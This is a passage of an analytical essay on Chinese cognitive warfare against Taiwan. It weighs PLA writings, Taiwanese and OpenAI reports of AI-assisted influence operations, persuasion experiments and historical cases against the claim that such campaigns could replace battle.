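Jia and Wang also rely on an earlier Chinese experiment, which has the same limitation of measuring only text. Its researchers gave ChatGPT outlines of 173 American foreign policy actions between 1950 and 2024, asked it to summarise the events and motives, and compared the emotional tone of its summaries with that of factual accounts. They found that ChatGPT made American actions look more legitimate and demonised America's opponents.

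The political argument doesn't depend on these experiments. Jia and Wang think whoever shapes first impressions has a large advantage, so states will want to strike first, and no treaty restrains them. Messages about conflict could also help cause it. A public flooded with warnings about a foreign threat will start to see the threat everywhere, and its government may then overreact to real risks or wrongly conclude that it has a brief window to act. Leaders also lose room to compromise.

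If they are right, an attempt to win without fighting could start a fight. They don't apply this to the PLA. Almost all the attackers in their article are American or Western, and they treat foreign warnings about Chinese cognitive warfare as accusations from those who are guilty of it themselves. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the attacker's nationality, so a Chinese campaign that convinced Taiwanese voters they were under attack could harden their resistance just as easily.

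Some of their own examples also suggest that audiences are harder to persuade than the theory implies. They say that Western propaganda about Chinese history has become less effective over the past decade, and that an American official's claim about "slave labour" in Chinese shipyards had almost no effect. They blame the poor quality of the messages and expect AI to fix it, but people who distrust a source may go on distrusting it even if its messages are better written.

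### Persuading a mind and controlling a brain

Jia and Wang explain in a footnote that cognitive warfare uses neurobiology to make messages more effective, and that it doesn't provide a way to change the brain's electrical and chemical signals without going through the senses. PLA authors often blur this distinction. Software that tries to persuade people exists and anyone can use it, but there is no weapon that directly controls what an enemy soldier believes or decides.

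PLA researchers encourage confusion between disrupting people's thinking and changing their beliefs by putting both in one list. The 2018 framework from the National University of Defense Technology, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes, lists six technologies. One measures an opponent's emotions, motives and needs. Another is "cognitive interference" with microwaves and light. Three others are for preparing subliminal messages, hiding them in other content and detecting the enemy's. The sixth strengthens one's own thinking. Microwaves might injure or disorient someone, but that is very different from making them believe something in particular.

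The practical work tends to involve the PLA's own people. Researchers at the same university studied whether subliminal messages could reduce soldiers' resistance to indoctrination, and the university tried some of these tactics on students in a class on the three warfares. More recently, *认知域作战中听觉刺激智能化系统模型建构应用研究* (2026), a Chinese paper on sound in cognitive domain operations, described a system closer to a meditation app than to brain control. It monitors soldiers' bodies and mental state and adjusts what they hear to calm them, relieve stress and help them concentrate, which may well be useful.

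### What has been documented in Taiwan

The evidence of actual use is better than it was in 2019, but little of it points to the PLA. Investigators can often show that a campaign came from China, and sometimes that it used AI, but they can rarely show publicly which organisation ordered it.

The largest counts come from Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency. In October 2026 it told lawmakers that it had counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false online information from China in the first nine months of the year, up from more than 1.69 million in the same period of 2025. In its report, as described in AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026), the bureau accuses China of trying to influence the November elections for mayors and county magistrates, and mentions AI-generated videos,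 fake accounts and large numbers of coordinated comments. It also alleges that China used AI to gather information about candidates' policies and polling, which would correspond to the profiling stage in the PLA papers.

These figures count items, including some that are only disputed, and don't show how many were made with AI or how many people saw them. The 48 per cent rise could partly reflect better detection. The bureau also works for the government the campaign targets, and Beijing has denied spreading disinformation or interfering in Taiwan's elections. Some of the activity requires no forgery. An investigation by Reuters and the Taipei research group IORG found that Chinese state media increasingly amplify real Taiwanese critics of the ruling party.

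*China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a smaller but more direct piece of evidence. Someone had left a line of an AI prompt in a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The line was an instruction to produce a version in Traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers, with a limit of 500 words. Someone deleted it within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the editing history. So at least one operator was using AI for the localisation that the Nanjing student had described in 2017, though we can't tell from the prompt who employed the operator.

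Older methods are still in use. In March 2026 Meta reported disrupting a network from China that posed as Taiwanese and criticised the ruling party. The network spent about 15,000 dollars on advertising, some of it paid in yuan. According to Jao, people seem to have coordinated it by hand.

### What OpenAI found

AI companies can see what their users ask for, which gives them evidence that outside researchers lack. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it had banned an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had been editing reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of China at home and abroad. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, calling the operations "large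 scale, resource intensive and sustained".

The same user asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but the model refused. CyberScoop reports that the user returned weeks later with prompts indicating that the operation had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI then found accounts posting similar hashtags and memes, but ChatGPT had not generated the posts, according to Taiwan News. The user's reports also described cruder tactics, in which operators posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident and forged American court documents to try to get social media content removed.

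The attribution is fairly strong, but it points to law enforcement rather than the military. As far as is known, ChatGPT did mostly clerical work. The user's reports also deserve some suspicion, since officials have good reason to make their own campaigns sound impressive. The matching posts support only part of what the reports describe.

A second group of cases followed in June. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two clusters of accounts that "likely" originated in China. The first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. According to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), its operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. The second cluster criticised American tariffs and technology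 policy in short comments and cartoons. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) adds that these users wanted help designing systems to monitor social media. This case comes closest to the full cycle in the PLA papers because the users asked for a model's help with both writing messages and monitoring the audience.

Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that neither campaign appears to have been effective. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reports that the data centre campaign had limited reach and that independent researchers still consider the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if opposition to them looks foreign, but many Americans worry about their electricity bills regardless of Chinese influence.

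### The company documents

Chinese companies already sell some of the tools that military authors describe. GoLaxy (中科天玑) offers systems that collect social media information and characterise online audiences. Leaked company documents, which researchers at Vanderbilt University analysed, are the main source for claims that it went further. Krypt3ia says the reported capabilities could support AI-assisted influence operations, but warns that monitoring public opinion also has ordinary commercial and government uses. Another firm, Xianjin AI, markets a product called "Advanced Cognitive Warfare" (先进认知战). The name is weak evidence of what the software can do, since a company that hopes for military customers would naturally borrow the PLA's vocabulary.

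## Could such operations replace battle, and do Chinese planners count on it?

Messages can win a war before it starts only if they reach people, change what those people believe, weaken their will to resist and lead their government to give in. Researchers have measured changes in belief reasonably well, but they know far less about the will to resist. There is no well-documented case of a government surrendering because of messages alone.

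### Reaching people and changing their minds

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counts Chinese posts but not how many people read them. According to AsiaOne, the bureau says that Chinese state media often start a story, which troll accounts and public relations firms then spread on Facebook, Threads, YouTube and forums. The origin of a particular post is often unclear. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that Taiwanese police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by mid-November. When journalists asked whether the disinformation came from China, a senior police officer said this was hard to tell because the people behind it hide their location. The 145 cases that were sent to the judicial authorities involved 193 Taiwanese suspects.

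We know more about how the material affects people who read it. In *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, Kao (2026) tested the effect of the China Times group, a Taiwanese media company whose owner has large business interests on the mainland, during the 2020 general election. Participants received an incentive to read the group's political news on a special website for two weeks, while a comparison group read its entertainment news. Kao tracked their browsing and surveyed them before and after. Of those who had not planned to vote for Han Kuo-yu, Beijing's preferred candidate, 15.9 per cent shifted towards him.

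That is a big effect for a hard-fought election, but it came mainly from voters with no party and those already friendly to China. Among people who had been dismissive of China, the news seems to have backfired. Kao also had to send participants daily reminders to keep them reading, which no foreign government can do. Han lost the election with 38.6 per cent of the vote to Tsai Ing-wen's 57.1.

An earlier experiment by Bauer and Wilson, *Reactions to China-linked Fake News* (2022), found a backlash across the political spectrum. Taiwanese participants saw a real rumour that defamed the government, and some also saw a rebuttal. Neither text mentioned China, but participants thought worse of the mainland afterwards. Those who saw the rebuttal also became more supportive of Taiwanese independence, including supporters of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with Beijing.

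Both results can be right. Kao's participants read a familiar Taiwanese outlet, while Bauer and Wilson's saw a rumour that many of them apparently linked to China without prompting. People may resent manipulation mainly when they notice it. If so, AI would help an attacker more by hiding where a message comes from than by making it more eloquent.

Surveys add little to this. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) describes a phone survey by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies disinformation. Respondents who got their information from influencers and fan pages tended to agree more with Chinese narratives. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports a similar pattern among TikTok users in surveys from November 2024 and March 2025. But people who already distrust the United States or their own government may prefer those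 sources.

### From opinions to the will to resist

Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026 were the most recent chance to see whether such operations have an effect. AsiaOne's *Taiwan votes in local elections as China sends warplanes, lambastes Taipei candidate* (2026) reports that Chinese warplanes surged around the island that day while state media attacked Puma Shen, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party's candidate for mayor of Taipei. Shen lost, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026), the party had its best local result since 2014. It won ten of the 22 cities and counties, up from five, and raised its share of the vote by 6.5 percentage points to 48.04 per cent.

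This doesn't prove that the Chinese campaign failed. Local issues decided most races, and the economy was growing at its fastest rate in nearly half a century. The interference might have lost the party some votes, or gained it some if voters resented it. The experts Chew interviewed think the aim is often to spread doubt and distrust rather than to elect anyone, and an election result might not reveal that kind of damage. Still, President Lai Ching-te's approval rating had just passed 50 per cent, its highest in eighteen months, which would be surprising if distrust of the government were spreading quickly.

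Distrusting a government is also very different from being willing to live under Beijing, and nobody has a good way to measure the gap. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026), in *Total War on Taipei*, point out that studies of Taiwan's will to fight rely on asking people to imagine a future war. In a real blockade, people may be less brave than they predicted, or braver, as many Ukrainians were in 2022.

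### The tank or the bomber?

Military history offers some evidence on the last part of the chain, in which a frightened or confused public makes its government give in. In *New Tech, New Concepts* (April 2022), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force who has worked on joint operation plans, asked whether AI aimed at human cognition would turn out to be like the tank in Germany's 1940 blitzkrieg or like the strategic bomber.

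Takagi worries that the United States could repeat France's mistake with tanks by fitting AI into its existing ideas about war while China finds a new use for it. France had many tanks that were better than Germany's but used them to support infantry, while Germany built a new way of fighting around tanks and won quickly.

The history of bombing, however, is a reason to doubt that such operations could replace battle. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet expected that air raids on capitals would terrify citizens into demanding peace. Takagi says that no country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing, which is a little too strong. The Dutch army surrendered in May 1940 on the day German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and historians still argue about how much the atomic bombs contributed to Japan's surrender. Fear of bombing may have hastened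 both surrenders, but German troops were already deep inside the Netherlands, and Japan had lost most of its navy and was under blockade.

Takagi also explains why the theory would appeal to Beijing whether or not it is true. Invading Taiwan would be very hard because currents and a shallow seabed make the strait difficult for submarines, missiles could sink landing craft, and the PLA has few landing forces and no experience of modern war. A surprise attack on American bases might bring the United States fully into a long war. Chinese theorists may therefore overestimate an option that avoids these problems, out of what Takagi calls "political necessity".

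### What Ukraine shows

Takagi's *The Future of China’s Cognitive Warfare* (July 2022) describes how Russia used disinformation in Crimea in 2014. Soldiers without insignia occupied the peninsula while Vladimir Putin denied that Russia was involved, and Western media carried his denial within hours. Russian outlets spread a false story about a massacre of pro-Russian residents in Odesa and another about American media covering it up, so that each made the other more believable. The deception delayed an international response.

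In 2022 a similar story about rescuing oppressed Russians persuaded few people outside Russia. The United States had published intelligence about the invasion in advance, and Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv. Takagi credits Ukraine and its partners with winning the contest for opinion, which brought Ukraine weapons. But troops with drones and anti-tank missiles saved the capital, and Takagi concludes that "cognitive warfare alone cannot win wars".

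Crimea supports this conclusion more than Takagi allows. He treats it as a success for information, but Russia took the peninsula with soldiers, many of them from bases it already had there, while the government in Kyiv was only days old. The lies gave Russia time to seize it by force. There was very little fighting, so Crimea is a good example of what some *PLA Daily* contributors hope for, but it doesn't show that messages can replace an army.

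Ukraine is weaker evidence about AI. Takagi concedes that Russia didn't use the futuristic technology that Chinese theorists have in mind, and he was writing four months before the release of ChatGPT. In March 2022 hackers put out a deepfake of Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, but it was crude, and he answered it with a real video the same day. A better fake might have caused more confusion, but Ukraine would still have had anti-tank missiles, American intelligence and a president who had decided to stay, and those did more to defeat the Russian effort than the poor quality of its propaganda did.

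Wars are also an incomplete test of the theory, because a campaign that succeeds completely leaves no war to study. Takagi writes that physical battles have subdued the enemy's will throughout history, but governments sometimes yield without a battle. In March 1939 the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed away his country's independence after Hitler and Göring threatened to bomb Prague. This comes close to Sun Tzu's idea of winning without fighting, but Hácha gave in to the threat from the German army and air force, and hardly to German propaganda.

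### Taiwan in August 2022

Less than two weeks after Takagi's second article, China put heavy pressure on Taiwan without starting a war. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, landed in Taipei on 2 August. Jing and Igarashi describe what followed as a combined campaign. Attackers hit government websites with 23 times as much traffic as on the previous worst day. Screens in 7-Eleven shops displayed demands that Pelosi get out of Taiwan. After she left, the PLA fired 11 missiles into the waters around Taiwan, some over the island. By 8 August, Taiwan's defence ministry had counted 272 pieces of disinformation intended to suggest that forced unification was coming, discredit the government and lower morale.

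Jing and Igarashi judge that the campaign failed. People in Taiwan were so used to Chinese threats that they carried on as normal, and the threats had been losing their force even before Pelosi's visit. They conclude that preparing for such a campaign and not overreacting to it can cancel or reduce its effect. Their evidence that the public stayed calm is thin, because it comes from a newspaper interview with a Taiwanese defence researcher and an article by a Japanese observer rather than a poll. Beijing may also have cared more about deterring further American visits than about frightening the Taiwanese public.

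People's calm during an exercise is also weak evidence of how they would react to a real blockade. Habit could even help an attacker, because people who have stopped paying attention to warplanes may be slow to notice when an exercise becomes an attack.

### How much do published articles reveal?

None of this settles what Chinese planners believe, since they could be counting on something that doesn't work. But the articles that foreign analysts quote are weak evidence of official plans. Takagi's example is *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book that two Chinese air force colonels published in a personal capacity in 1999. China never adopted it as strategy, but an English edition carried the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, and journalists and policymakers believed it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute was still making this mistake in August 2026, when it presented unrestricted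 warfare as a Chinese strategy.

Takagi himself comes close to the same error. He admits that Pang Hongliang's tiny machines for intimidating leaders are not an official plan, but argues that Pang matters because Xi Jinping has adopted the theory Pang worked on for nearly two decades. The government did adopt the term "intelligentized warfare" in 2019, when the defence white paper described it as on the horizon, but it can expect AI to change war without accepting everything Pang wrote.

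By 2026 Takagi had become more cautious. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (2026), he writes that people often mistake Chinese cognitive operations for "mind control", and that intimidating or manipulating senior leaders remains largely theoretical. He studied military theory essays in *PLA Daily* from 2023 and 2024, and found that most of the practical uses of AI in them were for understanding the battlefield, supporting decisions and running unmanned weapons. The essays did discuss cognitive domain operations, but mainly as mass persuasion rather than as a way to cause sudden psychological collapse. These are still signed essays, so they have the same weakness as evidence, but a survey covering two years of them is a better guide than one striking quotation.

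### A plan for Taipei

A more revealing text appeared in March 2025 in *Military Art*, a journal that the Central Military Commission oversees and that circulates only within the military. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who analysed the text, think the journal's restricted readership lets authors write more specifically and frankly. Of the three authors they name, Li Hengrui and Cheng Jinming are researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, and Wang Haiyuan teaches at a college of the People's Armed Police, a force that helps control China's population and might help control Taiwan's.

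They propose "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare" (大型城市全域失能战). They never name the city, but they almost certainly mean Taipei, because they claim that China has a legal right to it and expect a "strong enemy" to intervene. The goal is to make the city submit without occupying all of it or annihilating its defenders.

The PLA would blockade the city, cut off its supplies and attack incoming aid. It would bomb command centres and communication hubs, and use jamming, cyberattacks and deepfakes against news and social media. Drones and special forces would kill commanders and the people who operate critical equipment. Artillery would hit airport runways, electrical substations and sewage works, but the PLA would try to spare power plants and reservoirs that would be hard to rebuild. It would also use algorithms to send separate messages to soldiers and civilians, including "information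 munitions" hidden in videos and images on platforms such as Meta's and TikTok.

The authors call cognitive attack the "optimal means" for taking the city and expect it to end the fighting quickly. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga read this as a change in emphasis. Earlier PLA theory aimed to paralyse an enemy's military by destroying the flow of information, but here firepower is mostly used to make the enemy decide to surrender. Qi Jianguo called for much the same combination of hard and soft means in 2020, but in far less detail.

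The plan is to attack a city's essential services until its people give up, which is not winning without fighting. It is closer to what Douhet proposed than anything Takagi discussed, though a blockade and ground troops would add pressure that Douhet's bombers lacked. The plan has the same difficulty as Xue Yanxing's "fan wars", because it calls for persuading people through social media while degrading the city's services.

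The concept is not doctrine. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga say that the PLA would show it was adopting the concept by including it in Taiwan-focused exercises and continuing to invest in the capabilities it needs. For now, the concept is evidence of what some well-placed researchers recommended to their colleagues, which is still stronger evidence than a newspaper column. When writing for readers inside the military, those researchers planned for a blockade and bombardment.

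Other evidence also suggests that Chinese planners expect influence to make their army more effective rather than replace it. Officials at the Academy of Military Science say that China's military strategy now includes "national total war", in which civilian institutions such as the media and the financial system support the armed forces. A government that expected influence to replace its army wouldn't need to mobilise the whole country for war. PLA analysts drew much of this strategy from the war in Ukraine, where they believe American messaging, intelligence and cyber operations made Ukraine's army more lethal. Some even argue that American officials predicted a quick Russian victory as a "cognitive smoke bomb" to make Russia careless, though it is more likely that the officials were wrong.

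Articles for a wider audience use Sun Tzu's phrase more freely. Liu's *Systems collapse could knock out Taiwan without a fight, military magazine says* describes a May 2025 article in *Naval and Merchant Ships* that lists 30 to 40 "super critical" targets in Taiwan, including its liquefied gas terminals. According to the article, hitting them at the right moment would cut off power and water for days, destroy the will to resist and create the conditions to "win without fighting". Erickson (2026) notes that the article also considers using AI to find weak points and adjust the attack as systems fail, and that the magazine belongs to China's state shipbuilder. The magazine is therefore further from the people who write war plans than *Military Art* is.

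### Pressure without a deadline

Some analysts think that focusing on a single decisive campaign misses what China is actually doing. Gershaneck, in *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, writes that the Party is preparing to invade but hopes to annex Taiwan without a bloody war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that small acts of pressure add up and are shaking Taiwan's democracy "without China firing a single shot". In this view, propaganda can work without causing panic, by making people tired, divided and doubtful that the Americans will come, until a deal with Beijing seems sensible.

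This is more plausible than mind control, and Kao's experiment gives it some support. Many Taiwanese voters belong to no party, and if steady exposure can move them, a close election could bring in a government that Beijing finds easier to deal with. China also has a growing reason to try, since Jing and Igarashi point out that its population is ageing and its military has trouble finding recruits, so soldiers' lives are becoming more valuable.

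A friendlier government would still be far from submission. The KMT wants closer ties and peaceful coexistence, which is much less than Beijing wants, and most Taiwanese prefer to keep the status quo. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the KMT's outspokenly pro-China chair, Cheng Li-wun, as the most unpopular major politician in Taiwan, and many of the party's own candidates kept their distance from her in the 2026 campaign. Even the Foreign Policy Research Institute calls Taiwan particularly resilient, partly because people have learned to recognise Chinese campaigns after years of exposure to them. Slow pressure might still work over a generation, and no election result can refute that claim because its supporters set no date for success.

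### The American version

American officials now want similar capabilities. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office was starting a cognitive warfare initiative that should produce new capabilities within three to five years. Sam Gray, the office's chief technology officer for autonomy and AI, wants to disrupt how adversaries think and influence what they perceive and do. He described tools that would detect enemy material and respond with text, video and audio. He also wants to measure whether a narrative "resonated" and retrain the models if it didn't. His plan is close to the cycle of profiling, posting and monitoring in the PLA papers, and his interest in measuring resonance suggests that the Pentagon doesn't yet have a good measure of effect either.

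In that newspaper report, Sun Tzu's phrase comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and describes the aims of Chinese operations. Within a week, Giordano, an American analyst, had applied it to this Pentagon work, crediting the report.

The United States is building cognitive warfare capabilities without having agreed on what the term means. Congress ordered the Pentagon to define it by 31 March 2026, but Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026) reports that no public definition had appeared by September and that some people doubted the term described anything new. Gray says the United States is behind China in the technology. According to Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, China publicly rates itself behind the United States in strategic messaging and disinformation.
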